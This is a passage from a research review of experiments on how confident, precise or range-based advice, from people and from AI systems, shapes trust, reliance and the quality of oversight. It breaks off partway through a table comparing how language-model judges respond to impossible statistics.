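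In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each photograph. They rated confident advisers slightly higher than unconfident ones when the advisers were accurate (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), but lower when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). Participants moved 84% of the way to an accurate adviser's estimate and 54% of the way to an inaccurate one's. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they followed the advice.

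The second study had 377 participants in three groups. After each photograph, one group learned how accurate the adviser had been, another never did, and the third could buy this information for one lottery ticket, a high price given that participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The information arrived after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. The table shows how far participants moved toward the advice, as an average share of the distance between their initial estimate and the advice.

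| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but the other two are. Without information, participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and gave both the same average accuracy rating.

Where information was for sale, only 44% of participants ever bought any. Those with a confident adviser were less likely to buy it (35%) than those with an unconfident one (53%), and the adviser's accuracy made no difference. Checking confident advisers less would be sensible if advisers were calibrated, since someone who is right 95% of the time hardly needs checking. But it also means that people check overconfident advisers less, even though those advisers most need checking.

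Participants who bought no information moved 83% of the way to a confident adviser's estimate and 42% of the way to an unconfident one's. Those who bought some moved about as far toward either adviser's estimate (67% and 68%). Buying information may not have caused all of this difference between the groups, because participants chose whether to buy, and the groups could have differed in other ways.

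Participants' trust in an adviser also didn't always match how far they followed the advice. Those with a confident, accurate adviser rated them 4.41 when they had free information and only 3.54 when they had none, so they were somewhat wary of confidence they couldn't verify. But they followed the advice about as far in both cases, moving 84% and 89% of the way toward it, respectively. Sah and colleagues suggest that participants may have had little else to rely on. Asking users whether they trust an unverified answer could therefore make them seem more cautious in using it than they are.

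### Why outcomes alone may not be enough

The confident, inaccurate advisers in these studies were easy to catch. A source whose 95% confidence was calibrated would miss five times in a row about three times in ten million. Ordinary overconfidence is harder to detect, and the experiments in which Price and Stone named the confidence heuristic show how it can survive feedback.

In a study described by Wake Forest University (2001), college students watched fictional financial advisers estimate the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. According to Sah and colleagues, a moderate adviser and an overconfident one always agreed on the direction, but the overconfident one was 15 percentage points more certain, giving 80%, for example, when the other gave 65%. Both picked the right direction for 18 of the 24 stocks. The students saw how the stocks did and still preferred the overconfident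 adviser.

The students may have judged the advisers by how often each came closer to the outcome. The overconfident adviser came closer on all 18 stocks that both advisers got right. Suppose the moderate adviser always gives 75% to the favored direction and the overconfident one always gives 90%. A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The moderate adviser scores 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong, while the overconfident one scores 0.01 and 0.81. Over all 24 stocks the moderate adviser does better, with an average of 0.19 against 0.21, despite coming closer on only six of them. To see this, the students would have needed to notice how large the overconfident adviser's errors were, as well as how rarely they occurred.

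Sah and colleagues offer other reasons why their results differed. The students in Price and Stone's study made no estimates and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention. The gap in confidence was also much smaller in that study.

An honest adviser can lose credibility when people see only one outcome. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 258 people imagined following a financial adviser's forecast about a stock. The adviser called a substantial rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants then learned what the stock did and rated the adviser. Credibility averaged 6.97 when the more probable outcome had occurred and 3.92 when it had not. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser would regularly receive these lower ratings, because less probable outcomes sometimes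 occur.

The choice between words and numbers mattered only for the low-probability forecasts. An adviser who had said "about a 20% chance" kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely" if the stock rose, but less if it fell. Collins and Mandel explain that "unlikely" comes across as advice not to buy, while a 20% chance leaves the matter more open, so participants were judging whether the implied advice had worked out. This experiment didn't compare more and less precise numbers. But earlier work by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, which Collins and Mandel set out to replicate, found that after an unlikely event occurred, forecasters who had said "20%" or "10%–30%" kept more credibility than one who had used words. Exactness alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage of numbers in that earlier work.

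Some people discount high confidence without waiting for an outcome. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was very certain. Otherwise, the preference for confident or precise sources weakened or reversed in these experiments only when people saw outcomes and compared them with the source's claims. Precision makes this comparison possible, because a figure such as "3,172" electric-car households can turn out to be wrong. Moore and Bazerman observe that candidates for leadership, by contrast, often display confidence while avoiding any specific commitment. But a user who asked a chatbot for that figure would have to learn the true number, remember the chatbot's exact answer, and trust its next answer less because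 of the difference.

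## Twelve forecasting studies: adding a range makes people follow advice more

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, tested the effect of adding a range to advice in 12 experiments with 17,615 people. In 11 of them, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the increase was usually small. An AI system can often use a range in the same way, to admit uncertainty while still giving its best guess. This result contrasts with the weight-guessing markets, where buyers preferred the more confident adviser, which suggests that admitting uncertainty reduces an adviser's influence.

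### What participants saw and chose

In the first ten studies, American sports fans predicted the scores of upcoming basketball and football games or the number of hits in baseball games. After entering a number for every game, they saw each game again with a prediction from a statistical model or, in one study, a human adviser. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. The others saw the same best guess plus a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

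In most studies, participants then chose for each game whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and earned up to 25 cents for each accurate submission. In Study 3, they made a single choice for all seven games. In Studies 10 and 11, they could submit any number, and the researchers measured how far they moved toward the advice.

The last two studies used topics other than sport. In July 2020, participants in Study 11 predicted how many COVID-19 deaths the United States would have confirmed by August 1, and each saw one of 16 real forecasts. In Study 12, participants estimated how many of 100 people in an earlier survey had given a particular answer, such as preferring politics to sports.

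The table shows how often participants chose the advice or, for Studies 10 and 11, what share of the distance to it they moved.

| Study | Prediction | Range added | Best guess only | Best guess and range | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basketball points | 75% | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| 2 | Basketball points | 90% | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| 3 | Basketball points, one choice for all games | 90% | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
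| 4 | Baseball hits | 90% | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| 5 | Baseball hits | 90% | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| 6 | Baseball hits, random advice | 90% | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| 7 | Baseball hits, good or random advice | 90% | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
| 8 | Football points | 75% | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
| 9 | Football points | 75% | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| 10 | Football points | 75% | 30% | 32% | No |
| 11 | COVID-19 deaths | 95% | 48% | 52% | Yes |
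| 12 | Survey answers | 75% | 34.8% | 40.6% | Yes |
| 12 | Survey answers | 95% | 34.8% | 40.8% | Yes |

In the sports studies, people followed advice about 3 percentage points more often on average when it included a range, or roughly one more decision in 33. It isn't surprising that several studies failed to detect such a small effect. Gaertig and Simmons registered their analysis plans before collecting the data, so they probably didn't pick out favorable results afterwards.

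Following the advice more was usually wise. In every sports study that used good advice, the best guesses in the advice were on average closer to the outcomes than participants' own guesses, but participants still kept their own numbers most of the time.

### The same boost for random advice

Adding a range can also lead people to follow advice they would do better to ignore. In Study 6, the advice was random and less accurate than participants' own predictions, but adding a range still raised the share who chose the advice from 31.1% to 35.4%.

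In Study 7, some participants got good advice and others got random advice. Those who got good advice chose it about 8 percentage points more often, so participants had some sense of the advice's quality. But adding a range had about the same effect on both groups. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the range had no significant effect in Study 7 overall. The standard errors also suggest that the study could have missed a difference of up to about 6 points between the range's effects on good and random advice. Study 6 is better evidence that a range can make bad advice more persuasive.

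In Studies 4 to 6, some participants first saw 15 of the adviser's earlier predictions next to the actual results, with ranges if their later advice would have them. Seeing this record didn't significantly change the effect of adding a range, though in Study 6 those who saw it chose the random advice about 4 points less often.

So a range can raise reliance without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. One reason may be that all the ranges within each sports study had the same width, however hard the game was to predict, so they gave no information about which predictions to trust. In the baseball studies, good and random advice both came with a stated 90% chance that the total would be within nine hits of the best guess. A range that grew wider when the source knew less might help people choose between predictions, but these studies didn't test that.

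### How much width matters

Study 12 compared two range widths. For example, when the adviser's best guess was that 56 of the 100 people preferred politics, one group also saw a 75% range of 50–62 and another saw a 95% range of 46–66. The two groups followed the advice almost equally often, and any difference between them is unlikely to be more than about 3 points.

However, the two ranges express the same uncertainty, so a reader who understood them perfectly would have treated them alike. Both come from the margin of error for a survey of 100 people, and a 95% range must be about 1.7 times as wide as a 75% range to describe the same bell curve. The result therefore can't show how people would respond to 50–62 and 46–66 if both were presented as 95% ranges, which is the comparison that matters for detecting overprecision.

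The design did create overprecise ranges, though. For each question, the adviser's best guess was exactly right in one version, off by 5 in two and off by 11 in the other two. The 75% ranges extended 5 or 6 on each side and the 95% ranges extended 7 to 10, so both contained the truth in only three of the five versions, or about 60% of the time. Participants had no feedback that could have revealed this, and they followed the advice as readily when the stated confidence was 95% as when it was 75%.

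*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) varied the width of a range without stating a confidence level. Participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or saw a range half or twice as wide. They did not see the number as significantly more uncertain with the widest range than with the narrowest, though it was four times as wide. The researchers suggest that without more context, people may not have known whether a range of that size was large or small.

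Trust did depend slightly on the amount of uncertainty. Averaged over these ranges and similar versions in words, people's trust in the number was 4.06 on a seven-point scale with the smallest uncertainty and 3.75 with the middle level. The largest uncertainty did not reduce trust further. People may notice that an answer has a range but pay much less attention to how wide it is.

### Two ways a range could persuade

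A range could make an adviser look more competent. In Study 12, participants rated the accuracy of the advice at 5.37 out of 9 when it had no range, 5.67 with a 75% range and 5.77 with a 95% range, although the best guesses were the same. Their ratings of their own predictions did not change. When Gaertig and Simmons controlled for these ratings, the effect of the range on how much people followed the advice fell from 5.9 points to 2.1. This fits the idea that people followed the advice because they thought it more accurate, but the analysis was exploratory and correlational, so it can't establish the cause.

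A range could also change how people see their own guess. A 75% range of 30–60 points gives someone who predicted 70 a reason to reconsider, but not someone who predicted 50. To check for this, the researchers separated guesses inside the range from those outside it. For participants who never saw a range, they used the range shown to the other group.

Adding a range made people whose own guesses fell outside it significantly more likely to follow the advice in eight of the 11 studies where this analysis was possible. In Study 8, for example, the range raised the rate of following the advice from 57.8% to 66.2% for guesses outside the range, but only from 26.0% to 27.5% for guesses inside. In the COVID-19 study, people whose guesses fell inside the range moved less toward the advice when they saw the range, 37% of the way instead of 43%. They may have taken the range as confirmation that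 their guesses were good enough, though a guess near the edge of a range is usually less likely to be close to the truth than one in the middle.

This could also help explain why the two widths in Study 12 did equally well. More guesses fell outside the 75% range (80.5% against 69.1%), but the 95% range had a larger effect on each guess outside it (10.0 points against 7.7).

People who use a range this way are checking their own number against the advice, which is a problem for oversight because the check is only as reliable as the range. In Study 6, where the advice was random, adding a range raised following from 45.8% to 58.8% among people whose guesses fell outside it, and from 26.2% to 28.0% among those whose guesses fell inside. The range had the most influence on the people who disagreed most with the bad advice. Some of them surely had poor guesses, but an expert reviewer with a sound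 independent estimate could be in the same position.

### Ranges compared with words of doubt

Whether uncertainty reduces trust in an adviser depends on how the adviser expresses it. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons separated the confidence of the adviser from the certainty of the advice, in 11 studies with 4,806 people. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wording. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who began with "I am not sure, but I think". Other advisers gave a team a 57% chance of winning, called it "more likely" to win, or predicted a total between 197 and 217 points. Participants rated this advice at least as highly as a definite prediction, and when they had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. The exception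 was "probably", which lowered ratings when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

The benefit of a range seems to disappear when the number estimates a fact, such as current unemployment, rather than a forecast. In the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, of the number of tigers in India or of past global warming. Their trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 when it stood alone, 4.31 with a range, and 3.51 with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The small drop for the range was not significant in this experiment, but when four experiments were pooled, ranges reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

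The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and others as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range considered the figure a little more uncertain, but they trusted it about as much as the other readers did. This is close to what a developer would want from an honest range. However, these experiments measured attitudes, and people may follow a number more or less than their ratings suggest.

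Similarly, in a study of sea-level forecasts reported by Stanford News (2019), adding a best and a worst case to the most likely estimate raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. But there was no such gain when the forecast also said that storm surge could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. Unlike the range, that statement gives readers no limit on how bad the effects could be.

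The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc studied whether people make better decisions when weather forecasts include uncertainty estimates. In a series of experiments reported in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), non-experts consistently made better decisions with the estimates, although some forms worked better than others in particular situations. Joslyn and LeClerc later found that people also trusted climate projections more when they came with a 90% range.

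A range can help a road manager decide whether to treat roads for ice. Suppose the forecast low is 34°F, treatment costs $1,000, and ice on untreated roads would cost $5,000. Treatment is worthwhile if the chance of freezing is above 20%. If the 90% range is 28–40°F and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance is about 29% and the manager should treat the roads. If the range is 33–35°F, the chance is far below 1% and treatment would waste money. Unlike in the sports studies, the right decision here depends on the width of the range, since the best guess is the same in both cases.

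### When people still prefer a narrow answer

Differences in study design may explain why these results seem to conflict with the UN question, where most people preferred a narrow range that missed the true number to a wide range that included it. Those respondents knew the true number and saw no best guesses, and the width of one of their two ranges exceeded the number itself. In the 12 forecasting studies, participants always had a best guess, the ranges were moderate, and the outcome was still unknown when they decided. Gaertig and Simmons limit their conclusion to ranges that are neither too narrow nor too wide to be informative.

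There is some evidence that including a best guess matters. In a third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people read that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" barely affected their trust in the number, while giving only the range lowered trust by about half a point on the seven-point scale. However, "116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust by about as much, even though it included the best guess and the same range. In the 2018 advice studies, ranges replaced a point estimate without doing any harm, so a best guess isn't always essential.

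The kind of question may matter more. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) studied how investors judge companies' earnings forecasts. They argue that investors first decide whether a point or a range suits the subject, on the principle that a forecast's precision should match the subject's uncertainty. Companies appear to follow the same principle, since those with more uncertain earnings were more likely to give ranges.

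Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, tested a similar idea directly. They distinguish questions whose answers seem knowable with enough information from questions that seem to depend on chance. In one study, 700 people chose among five applicants for a stock trading job. The applicants had predicted either a share price of exactly $575 or a range, from $565–585 up to $495–655. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same stock, but people shown a chart of its past prices tended to choose more precise applicants than people shown a chart of its relative changes, which makes its movements look more random.

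Another of their studies used two games from the same basketball final, one already played and the other due that night. For each game, five people put the total score at 203, 200–205, 190–220, 170–230 or 140–260. Participants thought better of people who gave narrower answers when those people had watched the finished game and were reporting its score. For predictions of that night's game, participants preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide. Someone who paid attention to a game should know roughly what the score was, but nobody can know the exact score in advance.

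This explains much of the disagreement between the findings. A wide range suggests that the speaker doesn't know the answer when somebody could look it up or measure it, as with the number of UN members or the weight of a person in a photograph. In the forecasting studies, nobody could know the future scores, so giving a range suggests that the speaker understands the problem.

The survey questions in Study 12 fit this pattern less well. The 100 people had already answered, so the totals were fixed, but adding a range still increased advice-following by about 6 points. Participants may have realized that the adviser hadn't seen the results and was guessing too. If so, the effect of a range depends on whether people think the source could have known the answer. Users who assume that a chatbot can look up any fact might then trust it less for giving a range on a factual question, but welcome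 a range in a forecast. Gaertig and Simmons also caution that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions, where they may want a clear recommendation.

Readers also differ in how they interpret confidence. In Palmeira and Heath's research, reflective thinkers tended to take high confidence about uncertain matters as a sign of incompetence, while less reflective people took it as a sign of expertise. The reflective thinkers were people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The difference appeared both when people judged one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters. The research covered financial advice, product performance and sports.

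Palmeira and Heath also found that people see more expertise in advisers whose confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An adviser could seem more expert even by lowering their average confidence, if it varied more. That judgment is sensible if confidence varies because the adviser knows more about some questions than others. But an adviser could also vary it arbitrarily, and people would notice only by comparing the predictions with the outcomes.

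## Exact and rounded numbers from AI systems: what people trust

Players in Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues' pricing game preferred advisers who gave exact figures, but those advisers were people. *When do you trust AI?* (2021), an early consumer study by Kim, Giroux and Lee, tested whether exact numbers have the same appeal when they come from an AI system. In five experiments, people rated AI recommendations and other AI-generated information more highly, and were more inclined to act on them, when the numbers were precise rather than imprecise.

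Kim and colleagues proposed that precise numbers have their effect by increasing trust, and three of the experiments supported this. But the experiments don't establish that trust caused the effect, and Gaertig and Simmons's similar analysis of perceived accuracy has the same limitation.

The effect also depended on how accurate the AI's information was and, in another experiment, on the quality of the products it recommended. But a user who can't judge accuracy or quality may have little besides the precision of the numbers on which to base their trust.

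These experiments predate ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a language model. They also measured opinions and intentions, so they don't show whether people would copy a wrong number because it looked exact.

Other consumer research suggests that the effect might depend on purpose and familiarity. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To be precise (imprecise) in utilitarian (hedonic) contexts*, argue that precise numbers suit AI recommendations for practical purposes and imprecise ones suit those for pleasure. *The Numerical Precision Effect* (2021), which did not involve AI, looked at claims such as a folding phone surviving 54,986 folds rather than 55,000. The exact figure made people more willing to buy when the feature was unfamiliar, although the two figures differ by less than 0.03%. If the same is true of AI answers, exact digits will most influence the people who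 know least about the subject, who are also the least able to check them.

People may also adjust a number they doubt by less when it is exact, possibly because they adjust in steps that match its precision. Someone who thinks "3,172 electric-car households" is a little high might go down to 3,150, while someone who hears "3,000" might go down to 2,800. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) argue that exact numbers should have this effect only when people assume the speaker is cooperative and so has a reason for being exact. On that view, users who know that a language model can produce exact digits without evidence should stop giving those digits extra weight.

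The nearest recent experiment with a chatbot varied its wording instead of its numbers. In a student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026), 227 people read a conversation in which a chatbot advised a woman about online security or wearing a mask. Both versions gave the same advice, one in a precise style, as terse instructions, and the other more sympathetically. Trust in the chatbot's competence was the best predictor of whether participants would follow the advice, but the precise style had only limited effects on that trust. Neither version contained an estimate, so the study is weak evidence about how exact and rounded numbers affect trust.

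### Narrow and wide ranges from an AI

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of range width directly in *Balancing the Unknown*. In their first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 American houses from a few facts, such as living space and number of bedrooms. After each guess, they saw an AI's price range and could revise their estimate. The ranges extended between 3% and 90% on either side of a midpoint that participants did not see. With a midpoint of $100,000, the narrowest range would be $97,000–103,000 and the widest $10,000–190,000.

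Half the participants learned that the AI was uncertain because prices vary in ways the data can't capture. The other half learned that it was uncertain because it had seen too few similar houses. The researchers' fitted model implies that people moved these shares of the way from their first guess to the midpoint, on average:

| First guess | Stated reason for uncertainty | 3% range | 90% range |
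|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the range | Variation in prices | 87% | 57% |
| Outside the range | Gaps in the AI's knowledge | 86% | 42% |
| Inside the range | Variation in prices | 30% | 33% |
| Inside the range | Gaps in the AI's knowledge | 30% | 24% |

People relied less on wide ranges, and much less on any range that already contained their guess. The two effects reinforce each other, because a wide range is more likely to contain the guess. Some participants in Gaertig and Simmons's COVID-19 study also moved less toward the advice when they saw that their guess fell inside its range.

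But lower measured reliance may not mean lower trust. Suppose a participant first guesses $300,000, fully accepts the AI's range, and moves only to its nearest bound. That person would move more than 98% of the way to the midpoint if the range were $97,000–103,000, but only 55% of the way if it were $10,000–190,000. The drop in the first two rows of the table could therefore occur even if people believed wide ranges as readily as narrow ones.

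The reason for the uncertainty made no statistically significant difference, but with only 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Rude, Fox and Hershfield's results suggest that people mind a wide range more when it reflects a gap in knowledge, and the 42% in the table is consistent with this.

In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated apartment prices. All of them saw a range, and half also saw separate ratings, from "very low" to "very high", for the two sources of uncertainty. Average reliance was about the same with the ratings (45%) as without them (48%). Among people who saw the ratings, average reliance fell from 88% when both ratings were very low to 18% when both were very high. When both were very high, the median was zero, so at least half of the responses didn't move toward the range's midpoint. Some of these people may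 have rejected the advice, while others may have kept a guess that was already within the wide range.

Following the wide ranges less made sense, because in the first experiment the researchers set the midpoint's error at three-quarters of the stated uncertainty. The midpoint was about 2% off for a 3% range and could be as much as 68% off for a 90% range. A range's width therefore indicated how accurate its midpoint was, which it didn't in Gaertig and Simmons's sports forecasts. But the narrowest ranges always had accurate midpoints, so trusting them was never a mistake. An experiment on overprecision would need to include some narrow ranges that were badly wrong.

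### A category in place of a score

An AI system can also be less precise by giving a category instead of a number. In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), 150 loan specialists decided which applications to approve and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some saw an AI's exact score for the applicant, while others saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold.

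When specialists saw only whether the AI's score was above or below 50%, they were 4 percentage points more accurate and decided about 7% faster than with the exact score. They were also 6 points more accurate than with no AI. Thresholds of 30% and 70% did not work as well. When participants could choose what kind of help to get, over half preferred an above-or-below answer or no AI to the exact score.

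People can make better decisions with less detail if they tend to misuse the detail left out. A specialist who gives the AI too little weight might turn down an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying. If the AI reports only "above 50%", the specialist can't distinguish that applicant from much safer ones and is more likely to approve the loan. In this experiment, following the AI was the right policy, because the specialists' own reading of an application didn't help predict repayment beyond what the score already predicted.

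The coarser answer is a poor match for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. A reviewer who has found evidence against an application needs to know whether the score was 51% or 95%, because the evidence might outweigh the lower score but not the higher one. The coarser answer helped specialists follow a good signal, but the experiment doesn't show that it would help anyone notice a bad one.

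### When a confident AI loses people

Few experiments directly test precision in AI output. Kim and colleagues varied the number of digits, and Holstein and colleagues varied the width of the range. More often, researchers vary how confident the system appears, add a warning, or compare people with and without an AI. These experiments are relevant to precision only to the extent that people treat an exact answer as a confident one.

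In one of them, the AI's confidence made people less likely to accept its verdicts. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether statements about events such as car accidents and surgery were truthful. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, on a scale from –50 (certainly deceptive) to 50 (certainly truthful). The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

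People followed the more accurate AI more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the more they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. The researchers attribute this partly to people overestimating their own ability to detect lies. They also suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to make an accusation that could harm someone. The markets for advice about people's weights involved no such accusations.

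Some of the effect may come from the scale. Someone who ignored the AI and answered 10 every time would be 5 points away from a verdict of 5, 35 away from a verdict of 45, and 55 away from a verdict of –45. Their answers would make them seem averse to confident verdicts, and even more averse to accusations, although the AI had not influenced them.

The experiment also assigned confidence at random, so an AI's high-confidence verdicts were no more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones. Participants who overruled the 89% AI were usually making a mistake, but they were no more likely to be wrong when its stated confidence was high. Still, the result shows that a high confidence figure doesn't guarantee influence when acting on the answer has a social downside.

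### Estimating beans with a language model

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested warnings and other changes to advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many items were in two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. They gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and answered again. An estimate within 10% of the true count earned a bonus.

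The advice for each jar came in five versions, from far too low to far too high. Whether participants were wise to follow it depended on their first guess. If someone guessed 150 chickpeas and the AI suggested 250, moving toward the AI's number would help even though that number was badly wrong. A reviewer who checks only whether the advice is correct would miss this benefit, but it matters less when the reviewer must approve or reject the AI's figure as it stands.

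One group saw the advice unaltered. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with highlighting on words the model was unsure about, or in a form that gave guidance without stating the answer. These changes made people less likely to follow bad advice but also less likely to follow good advice, so they generally did not help people tell the two apart. The disclaimer did help with this on the logic questions, but not on the jars. Highlighting, the only change that showed where the model was uncertain, had the least effect on reliance.

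In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI than after they made the right one, so a reviewer's growing confidence is weak evidence that the review went well. The experiment didn't vary the number of digits in the estimates or add ranges, so it can't show whether "about 400" would have led to better judgments than "403".

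### Wrong answers and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A reviewer who doesn't know whether an answer is right can look it up, ask a specialist or refuse to approve it, but only if they notice their own uncertainty. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an AI's answer makes people less likely to notice it. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

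The researchers chose questions that the AI would nearly always get wrong. In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI could decide whether to consult it, and in the last one its answer appeared automatically. In some conditions, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often they declined.

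| Study | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In Study 3, with no money at stake, 28% of responses were correct without AI and 11% with it. The share of questions answered wrongly rose from less than half to about 87%.

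Confidence moved in the opposite direction. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. If an organization told reviewers to send a case to a specialist whenever their confidence was below 50, a reviewer with typical confidence would send these questions on when working alone, but approve an answer after seeing the AI's.

Financial penalties for wrong answers helped a little. Participants consulted the AI less often, and more of their answers were correct. But in Study 2, participants who had access to the AI and money at stake still lost about six cents per question on average, though they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

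The experiments used a model called Step 3.5 Flash because it failed on these questions, so they don't show that AI usually makes people less accurate. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right. It is reasonable to stop saying "I don't know" after consulting a source that has the answer, but people also stopped when the source didn't have it, and few of them seem to have noticed the difference.

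For overseers, this makes it more important that an AI system declines to answer when it is uncertain. If reviewers stop doubting once they see an answer, the system's signal of uncertainty may be the only warning left. Marcoccia and colleagues compared wrong answers with no AI, so they didn't test whether a range or an "I don't know" from the AI would have kept people cautious. Asking reviewers to write down their own answer first might help, but participants in the study by Bo and colleagues did that and still followed bad advice and became more confident after poor choices.

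### "80 of 100" or "65 to 95 of 100"

Developers can also describe a system's overall reliability more or less precisely. *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice* (Nguyen, 2026), a registered trial, is designed to test the effect of this precision on 300 people at a Vietnamese university. Participants estimate the calories in three photographed meals, see an AI's estimate for each, and then revise their own. Before they start, 125 of them read that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases. Another 125 read that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100 and that no more precise figure is available. The remaining 50 read nothing about accuracy. The trial is due to run until December 31, 2026.

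Everyone sees the same AI estimates, so the trial varies the precision of the claim about the system, not the precision of its answers. But the two are related, because a reader can use the claim to work out a range for each answer. An estimate counts as "accurate" if it is within 15% of the true value. If the AI estimates that a meal has 600 calories, a reader who takes "80 of 100" at face value could infer an 80% chance that the true value is between about 520 and 710. A reader in the other group could infer the same range, but with a confidence of anywhere from 65% to 95%.

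Nguyen predicts that the vaguer statement will lower reliance among people who dislike unknown odds and raise it among people who like them. Because these responses would offset each other, the average effect could be close to zero even if many people respond strongly. The trial measures attitudes toward unknown odds by having participants make choices about two urns, one with known contents and one with unknown contents. It is large enough to have a good chance of detecting the predicted pattern, but too small for a null result to rule that pattern out.

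The exact statement also has some false precision. A system that succeeds on 80 of 100 random test meals could plausibly have a long-run success rate from about 73% to 87%, because of sampling error alone. "80 of 100" is a correct count of past results, but a user deciding whether to trust the next estimate needs a forecast. In a related experiment, reported in *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) found that people's lack of information about what AI systems can do harmed adoption, and that disclosing even part of that information could make their decisions more efficient.

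## AI judges that believe impossible statistics, and what this could do in training

People increasingly ask language models to combine several estimates into one, which makes the models overseers as well as sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested how six models respond when one source's statistics are too precise to be possible. On average, impossible statistics increased the source's influence almost as much as valid ones did. Yet most models could spot two of the three flaws tested when they reviewed the claims separately.

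### An analyst who disagrees with everyone

In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The model then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented a figure. In the main comparison, nobody else in the chat agreed with the analyst. For example, the analyst might put retention at 49% while the others put it at 80%, 82% and 85%.

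The analyst's message about retention came in several versions, including these:

- 49%, with no details
- 49%, with a description of the method, which used 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts
- the same description, with a 95% range of 46–52%
- the same description, with a 95% range of 48.97–49.03% and a tiny p-value (the probability of getting so strong a result by chance)

The last range is impossible because a sample of 2,400 accounts gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. A margin of 0.03 points would require about ten million accounts. In the advertising chats, the impossible statistic was a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment that could not produce one below about 0.0003. In the disease chats, it was a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

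Pradhan and Goley measured influence by how far a model's estimate moved from the average of the other three sources toward the analyst's figure. In the retention example, the others average about 82%, so an estimate of 66% would be about halfway to the analyst's figure. The table shows the average movement across all three topics. In the last two columns, the model also had a checklist of statistical errors to look for.

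| Model | No details | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
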